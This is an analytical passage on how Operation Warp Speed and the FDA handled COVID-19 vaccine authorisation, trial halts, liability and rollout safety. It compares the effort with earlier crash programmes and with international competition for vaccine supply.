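The FDA asked for much more from COVID-19 vaccines, because healthy people would take them. On 6 October 2020 it published its requirements in *Emergency Use Authorization for Vaccines to Prevent COVID-19*. A company should have:

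- at least one well-designed phase 3 trial in which the vaccine prevented at least 50 percent of cases, with the lower end of the range of uncertainty above 30 percent
- a median follow-up of at least two months after the last dose
- well over 3,000 vaccinated people followed for serious side effects for at least a month
- enough severe cases of COVID-19, generally five or more in the placebo group
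- a plan to keep checking on people who received the vaccine after authorisation.

The 30 percent limit stopped companies from relying on a lucky result in a small trial. If 20 people on placebo fall ill and 10 on the vaccine, the best estimate is that the vaccine prevents half of all cases. But with so few cases, the true figure could be anywhere from slightly below zero to nearly 80 percent. A vaccine that prevents half of all cases would need about 160 cases in the trial to clear the limit.

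The severe cases were needed to check whether vaccinated people who caught the virus became sicker than unvaccinated people. If a vaccine had no effect on severe illness, five severe cases would all occur in the placebo group only one time in 32.

A very good vaccine could clear the 50 percent bar quickly, with about 20 cases, so the follow-up rule was important. It required a median of two months, meaning that at least half the vaccinated participants had to be followed for that long. Krause and Gruber, who both worked in the FDA's vaccine office, explained the choice of two months in *Emergency Use Authorization of Covid Vaccines* (2020). Side effects plausibly linked to a vaccine generally begin within six weeks, so two months leaves some time to notice and investigate them. It also gives a first sign of whether protection is fading.

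The two-month median follow-up was still much shorter than the usual six months, and the World Health Organization had proposed three months of follow-up on effectiveness. According to an FDA summary of their October meeting, the agency's advisers broadly agreed that it should accept nothing weaker than its new standard. Some advisers had concerns about the two-month median.

Waiting also put lives at risk, because people were dying of COVID-19 throughout the autumn. A one-month rule might have brought the first vaccinations forward by several weeks, though few doses were available. Krause and Gruber argued that a shorter period could destroy the scientific credibility of any authorisation. Nobody knows how many people would have refused a vaccine that the FDA had authorised sooner, so the rule's net effect on the number of deaths is unknown.

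### The nine-company pledge

The follow-up rule also settled a political argument. President Trump had repeatedly suggested a vaccine could be ready before the election on 3 November. On 30 August the FDA's head, Stephen Hahn, said the agency might authorise one before phase 3 was complete.

The FDA had already damaged its reputation that year. *Covid-19*, a news report by Dyer in the medical journal *BMJ*, describes how the agency withdrew a hasty authorisation of the malaria drug hydroxychloroquine in June. In August Hahn overstated the benefits of treating patients with blood plasma from people who had recovered, a claim he later retracted. A poll soon afterwards found that 78 percent of Americans worried that politics, more than science, was driving vaccine approval.

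On 8 September 2020 the heads of nine companies published a joint pledge, which Merck's *Biopharma Leaders Unite to Stand with Science* (2020) gives in full. They promised to make the safety of vaccinated people their top priority, and to apply for approval or emergency use only after a phase 3 trial had shown that a vaccine was safe and effective. The signatories were AstraZeneca, BioNTech, GSK, Johnson & Johnson, Merck, Moderna, Novavax, Pfizer and Sanofi. They included every company behind the six vaccines in Operation Warp Speed.

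The pledge was less strict than it sounded. Dyer points out that a company could still apply before its trial formally ended if early results were good enough. The companies also did not promise to publish their trial data, and the pledge included no penalty for breaking it.

No company broke the industry's pledge to wait for phase 3 data before applying in the United States, probably because applying early offered little gain. In its October guidance, the FDA said it did not expect to authorise a vaccine without the phase 3 safety data it had listed. An early applicant would have spent time on an application that was refused, and might have frightened future customers.

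On 8 September, however, a refusal was not yet certain, given what Hahn had just said. For about a month, the pledge helped guard against an early authorisation, as the guidance did later. Hahn explained that a company had to apply before the FDA could decide anything (Star-Telegram, 2020). If every company waited, an official who wanted to authorise a vaccine early could not do so.

Public distrust gave the companies another reason to wait. If one vaccine had gone wrong after a rushed approval, people might have refused the others too, which would have hurt every firm. In the game between two firms described earlier, this is like raising the accident losses that each firm bears itself. Russia had approved its Sputnik V vaccine in August without phase 3 results, but that vaccine was not competing for American customers.

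The administration was less willing to wait. Pharmaceutical Executive's *Industry backs clear FDA standards for COVID vaccine authorization* (2020) reports that the administration's opposition delayed the FDA's guidance on vaccine authorization for several weeks. However, two officials told KUNC that nobody had blocked the guidance and it had simply gone through review. The FDA eventually put some of its advice into public briefing papers for its advisers and issued the full guidance hours later, according to RAPS's *FDA issues COVID-19 vaccine EUA guidance after clash with White House* (2020).

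The requirement for a median of two months' follow-up after the final dose effectively ruled out authorisation before the election on 3 November. Pfizer began its trial on 27 July and gave the second dose three weeks after the first. To meet the requirement by election day, it would have had to give half its participants, nearly 22,000 people, their first injection by 13 August, 17 days after the trial began.

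The pledge and the guidance had nearly the same requirements, so it is impossible to tell from the outcome how much the pledge achieved on its own. The companies gave up little by keeping the pledge, and nobody offered any of them a large reward for breaking it.

### The AstraZeneca halt

Hours after the companies published their pledge, news broke that AstraZeneca had paused its trials. A woman who had received the vaccine in the British trial had developed a serious neurological illness. On 6 September the company stopped giving injections in every country, including the United States, where the trial had only just begun, so that independent committees could examine the safety data.

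The company did not disclose the diagnosis publicly. Its chief executive, Pascal Soriot, told a group of investors that the symptoms were consistent with transverse myelitis, an inflammation of the spinal cord that can cause weakness and paralysis (KFF Health News' *AstraZeneca Vaccine Trial Resumes In UK After Weeklong Pause*). Some experts criticised the company's secrecy. A volunteer in an earlier stage of testing had had similar symptoms, but investigators concluded that she had multiple sclerosis unrelated to the vaccine (KFF Health News' *NIH and FDA examine serious side effect*).

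The British trial restarted on 12 September, after an independent review and with the regulator's agreement. Brazil and South Africa also restarted their trials that month. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *AstraZeneca COVID-19 vaccine trial delays*, the FDA widened its inquiry on 1 October to earlier vaccines from the same scientists, to see whether similar illnesses had occurred. It let the American trial resume on 23 October, after reviewing safety data from all the trials.

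The American pause lasted 47 days, compared with six in Britain. Pfizer and Moderna continued their trials during that time, so AstraZeneca lost ground to its closest rivals. Britain's decision did not allow AstraZeneca to restart in the United States, because the FDA made its own judgement. This protected American volunteers from a company's impatience, but the longer inquiry may not have been necessary, since the FDA eventually agreed with the other regulators.

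*AstraZeneca will resume its Covid-19 vaccine trial in the US* (Fox, 2020) reports that government health officials and outside experts said the hold showed the safety process was working. Johnson & Johnson paused its own large trial in October, within six weeks of AstraZeneca's pause, and an independent panel investigated. Each company stopped its trial because one participant had fallen ill, even though both were racing to develop a vaccine.

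### Protection from lawsuits

Fear of lawsuits normally gives companies a reason to be careful. The Public Readiness and Emergency Preparedness (PREP) Act of 2005 removed most of that fear. It lets the health secretary issue a declaration protecting the makers and distributors of emergency products from lawsuits, and the secretary issued one for COVID-19 in March 2020. People can sue a manufacturer only for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, which is very hard to prove. Otherwise, they have to apply to a federal compensation fund.

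The objection is that a company will make more mistakes if it does not pay for them. Ordinary carelessness does not count as wilful misconduct, so someone harmed by a careless manufacturer has no case in court, and the fund has compensated only a small fraction of applicants.

The argument for protecting vaccine makers from lawsuits is that even a careful company would face many claims. At the rate in early reports, 300 million doses of Pfizer's vaccine would cause about 3,300 severe allergic reactions, even if no one did anything wrong. Many more people would fall ill by coincidence soon after an injection, and some of them would sue. Without protection, a company might reasonably refuse to sell the vaccine or demand a much higher price.

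The liability shield probably did little harm to the trials, because the FDA and the monitoring boards could see the results. It is more worrying in manufacturing, where mistakes are easier to hide. In early 2021, workers at Emergent BioSolutions' plant in Baltimore contaminated about 15 million doses' worth of Johnson & Johnson vaccine with material from AstraZeneca's. The FDA had not yet cleared the plant to release vaccine, so none of the spoiled batch reached the public. Inspection gave the protection that the threat of a lawsuit might otherwise have given, but only because the inspectors had to approve the plant first.

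Congress could have kept most of the benefit with a more generous compensation fund. Manufacturers would still have been safe from mass lawsuits, and people with rare injuries would have borne less of the loss themselves.

### Side effects after rollout

Even a very large trial will miss rare side effects. If nobody in a group of *n* vaccinated people suffers a particular side effect, the true rate could still, with 95 percent confidence, be as high as about

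$$\frac{3}{n}$$

A trial with the FDA's minimum of 3,000 vaccinated people could rule out only side effects more common than one in 1,000. Pfizer's trial, with almost 22,000 people in the vaccine group, could rule out those more common than about one in 7,000.

Severe allergic reactions were the first rare side effect to appear. By January 2021, the national reporting system had recorded 11.1 per million doses of Pfizer's vaccine and 2.5 per million of Moderna's, according to GAO. More than 70 percent began within 15 minutes of the injection. The trials had excluded people with a history of such reactions, so they were even less likely to detect them. Vaccination centres asked people to wait for 15 minutes after the injection, and the FDA warned people allergic to an ingredient in a vaccine not to take it.

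In April 2021, federal officials recommended pausing the use of Johnson & Johnson's vaccine after six women, out of about 6.8 million recipients, developed rare blood clots with low platelet counts. At that rate, a trial with 22,000 people in the vaccine group would be expected to produce 0.02 cases. Officials lifted the pause after ten days and added a new warning, and in May 2022 the FDA restricted the vaccine mainly to people who could not or would not take another one. European regulators linked similar clots to AstraZeneca's vaccine, and several countries stopped giving it to younger people.

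The mRNA vaccines occasionally caused heart inflammation, mostly in young men after the second dose. Early reports put the rate at about 40 cases per million second doses among males aged 12 to 29. The FDA added a warning in June 2021 but left the vaccines in use because it judged that their benefits outweighed the risk.

Six months of follow-up probably would not have caught these problems, because the allergic reactions began within minutes, the heart inflammation usually within days and most of the clots within about two weeks. The trials were too small to detect them, and no practical trial could have included the several million people needed to find the clots. The shorter follow-up did leave more doubt about slower side effects and about how long protection would last, so the FDA wanted the trials to continue after authorisation.

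Having several vaccines made it easier for officials to respond to the blood clots. They could pause Johnson & Johnson's vaccine while people continued to receive Pfizer's and Moderna's. With only one vaccine, a pause would have stopped the whole campaign, and officials would have had a much stronger reason to play down the clots.

### Why testing less did not pay

The FDA had the same legal power over hydroxychloroquine as over vaccines, yet it authorised the drug on weak evidence and had to withdraw the authorisation. The power to refuse was therefore necessary but not enough. For vaccines, the FDA could also measure the result, and it published the pass mark before any company applied. Officials and companies could not easily argue about whether 8 cases in the vaccine group against 162 in the placebo group was good enough. Where no such test exists, as with advanced AI, a regulator has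 much less to enforce.

Companies could not profit from cheating, because their vaccines had to pass a trial and a regulator's review. The purchase contracts also let them report a problem and pause a trial without losing their sales. AstraZeneca kept its order through a seven-week halt to its trial. Johnson & Johnson also paused its trial and received authorisation eleven weeks after Pfizer, but it still had a buyer.

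## What other public programmes show about when the method works

Operation Warp Speed had years of research to build on and a product that a regulator could test. Many of the problems people now want to tackle the same way lack one or the other. Earlier crash programmes, including some that failed, are a better guide to when the method works than one success.

### The five conditions

D’Souza and colleagues propose five conditions that a problem should meet before a government launches a mission programme to solve it:

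- It is important enough to the nation that leaders will give it money, authority and political cover.
- It is urgent, with losses that mount every week or a date after which a solution loses much of its value.
- Solving it takes unusual coordination across agencies and industries. If one agency can manage with its normal procedures, it should.
- The technical goal is well defined, as 300 million doses by January 2021 was.
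- The commercial market is inadequate, because a firm would earn far less from the invention than it is worth to society, or would earn no more by hurrying.

Alzheimer's disease is a poor candidate on this test. A cure might be worth trillions of dollars, but it would also make its inventor rich, and the disease doesn't spread from one person to the next. D'Souza and colleagues think carbon removal fits much better, because almost all the benefit goes to people other than whoever pays for it. They cite an official estimate that each ton of carbon dioxide does $190 of damage, and suggest a programme to remove it for less than $100 a ton. The War on Drugs fails the test because no invention would end drug abuse.

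Most of these conditions concern whether a programme is worth its cost. Of them, a well-defined goal is the best indicator of whether a programme will succeed, but it does not guarantee success. D'Souza and colleagues list the Strategic Defense Initiative, the American plan for missile defence in space, among the missions that had a clearly defined objective. It cost $63 billion in 2023 dollars and ended in 1993 without deploying a space-based defence.

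The evidence for the conditions is also rather weak. D'Souza and colleagues found past missions by asking a chatbot, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for a list and removing the unsuitable answers. Their table gives each programme's goal and cost but not its result, so it cannot show whether programmes that met the conditions did better than those that didn't.

### Technology readiness levels

NASA and the Defense Department grade a technology's maturity on a scale of nine technology readiness levels, from basic research at level 1 to regular use at level 9. Around levels 3 and 4, researchers show that an idea works in the laboratory, and around levels 6 and 7 they test a prototype in realistic conditions. D'Souza and colleagues estimate that mRNA vaccines were at about level 6 or 7 just before the pandemic. They think missions suit technologies in the middle of the scale. Near the bottom nobody knows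 what to build, and near the top the remaining job is to spread an existing technology, which is more like building a railway.

Crash programmes apply science better than they create it because money mainly speeds up work that people can do side by side. Six teams can build six factories in the time one team takes to build one. When each task depends on the answer to the one before, as it often does in basic research, six one-year tasks take six years. If each task has three possible answers, a government that tried to save time by preparing for all of them would need 243 teams for the sixth task.

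Immature technology is also hard to buy with pull funding. A contract that pays for results has to describe what the finished product must do, and nobody can write a useful description while the science is unsettled.

### The atomic bomb

The Manhattan Project fits this view poorly because it started with very immature technology. Scientists had discovered nuclear fission only in December 1938. The first controlled chain reaction took place in December 1942, when the Army was already committing to full-size plants.

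The planners did not know which methods would work, so they paid for several at once as insurance against failure. A uranium bomb needs uranium-235, which makes up only 0.7 percent of natural uranium. As D'Souza and colleagues describe, the project built large plants for three ways of separating it before anyone had finished testing them. It also built reactors to make plutonium, which can fuel a bomb instead of uranium. None of the three separation methods could produce enough bomb-grade uranium in time by itself, so in 1945 the engineers ran the plants in sequence, each one enriching the uranium further.

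The Manhattan Project cost $37 billion in 2023 dollars. About 4 percent went to Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bombs, and most of the rest went to the plants. So the money mainly bought engineering, but the project still shows that a government can start earlier than the readiness scale would suggest if it is prepared to pay for every plausible route.

A programme set up to beat a rival may continue after the rival drops out. The United States started the Manhattan Project because it feared a German bomb. Late in 1944, Allied investigators found that Germany was nowhere near having one. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the project, but nearly everyone else stayed, and the first test took place two months after Germany surrendered.

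### Penicillin, influenza and anthrax

By 1941 doctors at Oxford knew that penicillin worked, but they could hardly make any. Their first patient, a policeman, began to recover but died after the supply ran out, even though the doctors had been extracting the drug from his urine and reusing it.

The American government treated penicillin as a production problem. Scientists at a Department of Agriculture laboratory in Illinois found a better way to grow the mould, in deep tanks fed with a by-product of corn processing, and isolated a more productive strain from a rotting melon. The War Production Board then coordinated about 20 companies and gave them priority for equipment. The government spent about $8 million on six plants, while the companies invested about $23 million in their own, which they could quickly write off against tax. American output rose more than 300-fold, from 21 billion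 units in 1943 to 6.8 trillion in 1945.

At the same time, around a thousand British and American chemists tried to synthesise penicillin without the mould. They had the same urgency and the same guaranteed customer, but nobody was sure of the molecule's structure until near the end of the war. They never produced a useful amount, and the first practical synthesis came in 1957. This comparison is the closest thing to a controlled test of the readiness argument, since the two efforts differed mainly in how much scientists already knew.

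Vaccines followed a similar pattern. According to D'Souza and colleagues, a wartime commission developed the first influenza vaccine licensed in the United States in less than two years. Scientists had been working towards one since the 1930s, and the commission combined their knowledge of how to isolate, grow and purify the virus with new manufacturing and testing methods. In a trial on about 12,500 men in 1943, the vaccine prevented roughly 70 percent of cases. It failed in 1947 because the virus had changed, so even after a successful crash programme, somebody had to keep the vaccine up to date.

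The wartime effort against anthrax failed. Researchers understood the disease less well, and by the end of the war they had still not identified the protein that a vaccine has to teach the immune system to recognise. The United States licensed its first anthrax vaccine in 1970.

### COVID-19 tests and treatments

Operation Warp Speed also paid for tests and treatments, using the same kinds of contract and the same split between scientific and operational leaders, but the results were more mixed.

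The National Institutes of Health started its testing programme in April 2020 with $1.5 billion. D'Souza and colleagues credit it with contributing to 32 authorised products and more than 840 million tests. But the United States had been slower than South Korea and some other countries to begin widespread testing, and most of the programme's tests arrived too late for the first wave.

Among treatments, officials first favoured monoclonal antibodies, laboratory-made copies of the proteins that the immune system uses against a virus. Companies could manufacture them fairly easily, and doctors could use them to prevent or treat infection. As with vaccines, the government paid for production before the trials finished. The virus then evolved and the antibodies lost much of their effect. By November 2020 the FDA had authorised four treatments, but it had already withdrawn its authorisation for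 one of them, hydroxychloroquine. In April 2021 it withdrew its authorisation for a second, the antibody bamlanivimab, as a treatment on its own.

One part of the treatment programme would be worth copying. A government-backed group of researchers tested several drugs against a single control group. In a hypothetical example where each drug and each control group needs 500 patients, testing four drugs separately takes 4,000 patients, while testing them together takes 2,500.

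D'Souza and colleagues say that tests and treatments had smaller budgets, less clearly defined portfolios and looser management than vaccines, but that judging these programmes precisely would take more research. Money may not have been the main difference. "A treatment" covers many kinds of drug for patients at different stages of illness, so it is a much vaguer goal than a vaccine that prevents half of all cases.

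### SEMATECH

In the mid-1980s Japanese companies overtook American ones in the world market for computer chips. In 1987, fourteen American chip makers, including Intel, IBM and Texas Instruments, formed a research consortium called SEMATECH. The Defense Department contributed about $100 million a year and the members matched it. Federal support totalled more than $800 million when it ended in 1996.

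SEMATECH is a useful example of rivals cooperating with public money, although it was not a mission programme because it had no single product to deliver. The members first planned to develop manufacturing methods together, but soon found that they did not want to reveal their best methods to one another. They turned instead to improving the machines they all bought from the same suppliers, which helped every member without requiring any of them to give away an advantage. They kept competing to design and sell chips.

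American firms regained the lead in the early 1990s. SEMATECH's contribution is hard to separate from the effects of a trade agreement with Japan, new competition from South Korea and the success of Intel's microprocessors, which all helped in the same years. Irwin and Klenow (1996), in *High-Tech R&D Subsidies*, compared members with other American chip makers and estimated that membership reduced a firm's own research spending by about 9 percent, or $300 million a year across the consortium. They interpret this as a sign that members stopped duplicating one another's work. If so, the consortium saved its members more than it cost them, and they might have paid for it without a subsidy. The SEMATECH board's 1994 decision to do without federal money after 1996 fits that interpretation.

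Cooperation within the consortium was meant to strengthen its members against Japan. Public money can therefore encourage domestic rivals to cooperate while intensifying their race with foreign competitors.

### The Human Genome Project and Celera

The Human Genome Project was a public effort to read the three billion chemical letters of human DNA. It started in 1990, was planned to take 15 years, and cost $7 billion in 2023 dollars. In 1996 its laboratories, which were in several countries, agreed to put new stretches of sequence on the internet within 24 hours for anyone to use, so no laboratory could withhold its results.

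In May 1998 the biologist Craig Venter and the maker of the leading sequencing machines announced a company, soon named Celera, that would finish sequencing the human genome by 2001 for about $300 million. The public project divided the genome into large pieces whose positions it knew, then read each piece. Celera broke up the whole genome, read the fragments and used computers to put them in order. This was quicker but riskier, because about half the genome consists of repeated sequences, which made it easier to put fragments in the wrong place.

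Daily release let Celera combine the public data with its own, while the public laboratories could not see Celera's data. But each release also reduced what Celera would have to sell, because it could not charge for a gene that was already free. Daily release also gave the public scientists a reason to hurry, because any gene they reached first stayed open to everybody.

The public project brought its finishing date forward from 2005 to 2003. It also decided to produce a rough draft of about 90 percent of the genome first, and later moved the draft's target date from 2001 to the spring of 2000. Competition probably explains much of the change, but not all of it. Celera's parent company also sold its new machines to the public laboratories, which would have worked faster with them even without competition.

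The draft suffered in quality, with about 150,000 gaps that the public scientists spent the next few years filling. By 2004 they had reduced the number to 341 and covered about 99 percent of the part of the genome that contains most genes. The hurry did little lasting damage, because scientists could correct a rough sequence later and it injured nobody in the meantime. A race to release a dangerous product could injure people before anyone corrected its faults.

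On 26 June 2000 Venter and Francis Collins, who led the public project, announced their genome drafts together at the White House. A Department of Energy official had arranged private talks between the two men that spring. The joint announcement divided the credit, much as the prize can be split in the game between two firms. But both sides had nearly finished by then, so it came too late to affect how fast they worked.

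Celera's restrictions had a more lasting effect. Businesses had to pay to use its data, and academics could not freely share it. The restrictions on each gene ended once the public project had also sequenced it, by 2003 at the latest. Heidi Williams (2013), in *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation*, studied nearly 1,700 genes that Celera had held. She estimated that the restrictions reduced later research and the development of genetic tests by 20 to 30 percent. Because Celera's genes might have been less interesting, she also compared the same genes before and after the restrictions ended, and again found that the restrictions had reduced work on them.

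Property rights do not always discourage later work. In *How Do Patents Affect Follow-On Innovation?*, Sampat and Williams (2019) compared genes in successful and unsuccessful patent applications and found no important difference in later work. One possible reason is that a patent makes the sequence public, while Celera's contracts limited who could see it.

### The end of the vaccine partnership

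D'Souza and colleagues think missions are hard to sustain because they depend on exceptions. Regulators and managers will let someone override their normal authority in an emergency, partly because they expect the override to be temporary. The office that had coordinated American military research fell apart once the emergency of the Second World War was over.

Operation Warp Speed always had an end date. GAO, which audited the handover in January 2022, records that the first agreement between the health and defence departments ran to 31 January 2021. The departments extended it to May and then to the end of December, with the operation renamed the Countermeasures Acceleration Group. D'Souza and colleagues date the operation's decline from Slaoui's departure in February 2021, so they say it lasted no more than a year.

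By September 2021 the government had acquired enough vaccine for 373 million people, so the partnership had done much of its job. But the virus was still changing, and the government needed to arrange boosters and prepare for new variants. A new office in HHS took over this work.

The handover was difficult because military officers had led most of the vaccine work. In September 2021, 76 of them were still assigned to the partnership. They trained their civilian replacements for about a month and then assisted them for a while. GAO found that HHS had assessed its staffing in seven areas of work and found gaps in four, including security and vaccine supply, but had no documented plan to fill them. A senior official had approved the handover of five areas, but the paperwork did not show what HHS had to achieve first or whether it had done so. The Defense Department agreed to keep helping with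 purchases until at least September 2023.

GAO made five recommendations, and its later updates show how slowly an ordinary department rebuilds the capacity an emergency team had. HHS approved a hiring plan in June 2023 and had made its first group of temporary staff permanent by November 2024. It also eventually documented that it had asked the vaccine companies what lessons they had learned. GAO closed four recommendations as implemented. The fifth called for a proper schedule of the remaining vaccine work, and GAO dropped it because the work ended before HHS produced one that met the standard.

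### The mRNA cancellations and what followed

In May 2025 HHS cancelled a $766 million contract with Moderna for vaccines against bird flu and other diseases, according to Undark's *Under Trump, mRNA Skepticism Threatens a Promising Technology* (2026). On 5 August HHS announced that it was winding down mRNA vaccine projects at its agency for emergency medical products, a decision that affected 22 projects worth nearly $500 million. The official list includes proposals from Pfizer, Sanofi and others that had not yet received any money, though press reports often describe all 22 projects as cancelled contracts. HHS let some nearly finished contracts continue, and the decision did not affect other uses of mRNA.

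The health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., said the data showed that mRNA vaccines "fail to protect effectively" against infections such as COVID-19 and flu. Rosen reports in *mRNA vaccines hold promise for many diseases* that scientists called the official reasons factually incorrect. The COVID-19 vaccines became worse at preventing infection as the virus changed, but they continued to protect people against severe illness.

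Marty Makary, then head of the FDA, later gave a different reason. In BioSpace's *FDA’s Makary Backs mRNA Vaccines*, he says the agency believes in the technology, but that companies which made more than $50 billion from it "can fund their own research". This argument concerns the fifth condition, and it is reasonable for products with a ready market, such as a seasonal flu vaccine. It is much weaker for a vaccine against a pandemic that may never happen, because even a rich company has little reason to develop one unless a government promises to buy it.

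Private money had not filled much of the gap by March 2026. Drew Weissman, whose research made mRNA vaccines possible, told Undark that companies' contribution was "very minor". Moderna received $54 million from an international partnership for epidemic vaccines, about 7 percent of the value of its cancelled contract. In January its chief executive said the company did not plan to invest in new late-stage vaccine trials, and blamed growing opposition to immunisation among American officials.

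The official attitude then partly softened. In February 2026 the FDA refused to review Moderna's mRNA flu vaccine, but reversed that decision a week later. It approved the vaccine on 5 August, exactly a year after the cuts, as BioSpace's *After a brief storm of political headwinds, mRNA is back* points out. Experts in Live Science's *The FDA approved a new mRNA vaccine* caution that this does not mean the government has embraced the technology. An approval lets a company sell a finished product but does not fund the early research that a future crash programme would need.

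The US government has also returned to mRNA technology, this time to treat cancer. The National Cancer Institute planned to start a partnership with drug companies and charities in December 2026, with about $200 million, to speed up the development of vaccines tailored to each patient's tumour. Qubit's *A covid mintájára gyorsítanák fel a rákvakcinák fejlesztését az Egyesült Államokban* (2026) reports that the organisers modelled the partnership on the COVID-19 effort.

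By the five conditions, this is a doubtful candidate for a full mission. Cancer kills about 600,000 Americans a year, but the market for a cure is already large. Merck and Moderna have reported good results from a trial of 1,137 people with melanoma, a skin cancer. The science is also less settled than it was for COVID-19 vaccines. Noguchi (2026) reports in *What the latest on mRNA vaccines means for cancer* that researchers do not yet understand why some trials succeed and others fail. Asianet Newsable's *BNTX, NVAX, MRNA Lead Vaccine Rally* reports that in a small pancreatic cancer trial, seven of the eight patients whose immune systems responded to the vaccine were alive up to six years later, compared with two of the eight who did not respond. This result is encouraging, but the patients who responded may have been healthier to begin with. In August 2026 BioNTech stopped a trial of a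 similar vaccine against colorectal cancer, one of the partnership's first targets, because the trial was unlikely to succeed.

The planned budget is about 1 percent of what Operation Warp Speed cost, and the pace is correspondingly slower. Small trials will take about three years, followed by at least four years of larger ones. The slower pace lets the programme learn from each round of trials before it pays for the next, which suits the state of the science. The programme will also have to keep its political support through two presidential elections.

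## How countries competed for vaccines

D'Souza and colleagues note that Operation Warp Speed's doses were meant for Americans. Other governments also ordered doses for their own people. Within each country, public money helped firms and agencies work together. But the same contracts made countries compete for early doses, because a factory can fill only one order first. Critics called this vaccine nationalism, meaning that each government put its own population first during a worldwide emergency.

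### Orders and places in the queue

By mid-August 2020 the United States had ordered 800 million doses and Britain 340 million, according to *COVID-19 vaccine inequity in African low-income countries*. That was about two and a half doses for every American and five for every Briton, months before either country authorised a vaccine. *More Pain, More Gain!* counts at least 45 advance purchase agreements that governments signed before 2021. The United States, Britain, Canada, the European Union and Israel held 38 of them. Low-income countries began buying only in January 2021.

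Britain ordered five doses per person, spread over six vaccines, any of which might have failed. If only Pfizer's vaccine had succeeded, the 30 million doses ordered from Pfizer would have covered 15 million of Britain's 67 million people. Shao (2024), in *Hoarding Vaccines or Hedging Vaccine R&D Risks?*, defends large orders as a hedge against such failures, and adds that a vaccine with a shelf life of three to six months is unsuited to hoarding. *“No Regrets” Purchasing in a pandemic* accepts that buyers were guarding against failure, but finds that they overestimated the risk and so bought too much.

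Competition between countries became a problem once several vaccines worked. If a factory makes 10 million doses a month and country A orders 60 million before country B orders any, B waits six months, even if A turns out to need only 20 million. If A's order also pays for a second production line of the same size, B waits three months. An order can therefore add to the world's supply or only determine who gets doses first, and many of the large orders did some of both.

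Some governments also blocked vaccine exports. The American contracts gave the government ownership of the first vaccines made in the United States, as Bown (2022) explains in *COVID-19 vaccine supply chains and the Defense Production Act*. From January 2021, companies needed permission to export vaccines from the European Union, and in March Italy refused to let about 250,000 AstraZeneca doses go to Australia.

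By the end of January 2021, more than 90 million people worldwide had received a vaccine. *Relational solidarity and COVID-19* puts the number in sub-Saharan Africa, home to about a billion people, at 25, excluding clinical trial participants. *Estimating the impact of COVID-19 vaccine inequities* (Gozzi, Chinazzi and colleagues, 2023) found that by 1 October 2021 high-income and upper-middle-income countries had given more than 100 doses per 100 people. Lower-middle-income countries had given slightly more than 40, and low-income countries 3.6.

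### COVAX and India's export halt

The World Health Organization (WHO) and its partners set up COVAX in 2020 to buy vaccines jointly and share them fairly. Joint buying insures countries against ordering a vaccine that fails. Suppose four small countries can each afford to order one vaccine, and each vaccine has an even chance of working. A country buying alone has a one in two chance of getting nothing. If the four countries order different vaccines and share whatever arrives, that chance falls to one in 16, provided the vaccines don't fail for the same reason.

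The richest countries had the least reason to rely on the pool. They could order all four by themselves, so they had little need of its insurance, and they could expect their doses sooner if they bought them directly.

COVAX aimed to secure 2 billion doses by the end of 2021 and vaccinate 20 percent of people in the countries it served, according to *COVID-19 Vaccination in Developing Nations*. By mid-January 2022 it had delivered 1 billion doses, about half its target. Pfizer had agreed to sell COVAX only 40 million doses, and *Understanding the challenges to COVID-19 vaccines and treatment options* records that little more than 1 million had arrived by mid-May 2021.

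COVAX therefore depended heavily on the Serum Institute of India, the world's largest vaccine manufacturer, which made AstraZeneca's vaccine under licence. In late March 2021, as infections rose steeply at home, India stopped nearly all vaccine exports, though officials denied imposing a ban. Two months later, COVAX's partners expected to be 190 million doses short by the end of June. The Serum Institute did not resume deliveries to COVAX until late November.

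India's halt to vaccine exports was understandable, as the country was recording more than 300,000 new cases a day by late April. But it exposed a weakness in pooled purchasing. COVAX's contract was with the manufacturer, and such a contract does not prevent the manufacturer's government from blocking exports.

*Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination* (Watson, Barnsley and colleagues, 2022) mentions other problems besides export limits: manufacturers that broke their contracts with COVAX, unpredictable deliveries of doses close to their expiry date, and people's reluctance to be vaccinated.

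### American priority orders and foreign factories

Vaccine factories also competed for materials. Under the priority ratings on American contracts, suppliers had to serve American vaccine production before other customers, including those abroad. In March 2021 the head of the Serum Institute, Adar Poonawalla, said that American raw materials were running out (Tong, 2021, *Indian drugmaker says U.S. is hoarding vaccine ingredients*). In April he publicly appealed to President Biden and accused his administration of embargoing exports. The head of the German company CureVac made a similar complaint, and President Macron of France called on the United States to end its "export bans".

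The Carnegie Endowment (2021) argued that the ratings had restricted the Serum Institute's supply of essential ingredients for its version of the AstraZeneca vaccine, and of many more ingredients for the Novavax vaccine it was preparing to make. Bown and Bollyky (2021) replied that the ratings had not caused the worldwide shortage and that ending them would not fix it.

Vaccine makers grow cells in large disposable bags, which were scarce during the pandemic. In May 2021, one important supplier said its bags took 16 to 18 weeks to arrive, and its customers reported waits of 10 to 12 months for bags from other suppliers. Because of this shortage, giving American factories priority lengthened waits abroad, even without an export ban.

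Bown calls talk of an export ban factually incorrect, but he identifies two ways the ratings may have made the shortage worse. Suppliers could not charge more for a rated order than for an unrated one, so they had less reason to build extra capacity. American officials also knew what American factories needed but had little idea what factories in India or Europe needed, so they could not send a scarce part to wherever it would yield the most vaccine.

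The United States began working on the problem with European officials in March and with Indian officials in April, and shipped materials to the Serum Institute and CureVac that spring. In June it removed the priority ratings from the AstraZeneca, Novavax and Sanofi contracts. Those ratings had given American factories priority for materials to make three vaccines that Americans could not use, because the FDA had not authorised them.

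It is unclear how many doses other countries lost because of the ratings. In 2021, the Serum Institute still made about 40 percent more doses of AstraZeneca's vaccine than all American factories made of all COVID-19 vaccines. Bown also points out that any foreign manufacturer that missed its targets could conveniently blame the ratings, and that India offered its own vaccine makers no subsidy until April 2021.

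### Estimates of the deaths

Three groups of researchers have estimated how many people died because vaccine supply was unequal. Each group fitted an epidemic model to the deaths in each country, then reran it with a different supply.

| Model | Change to the vaccine supply | Countries | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watson and colleagues | Extra doses, so that every country COVAX supported reached 20 percent coverage | 83 | 156,900 fewer deaths |
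| Watson and colleagues | Extra doses, so that every country reached 40 percent, WHO's target | 185 | 599,300 fewer deaths |
| Moore and colleagues | The same total supply, shared equally by population | 152 | 1.3 million fewer deaths |
| Gozzi and colleagues | Extra doses, to match the American rate of vaccination | 20 poorer countries | 54 to 94 percent fewer deaths, depending on the country |
| Gozzi and colleagues | The same doses, starting on the American date | 20 poorer countries | 6 to 50 percent fewer deaths |

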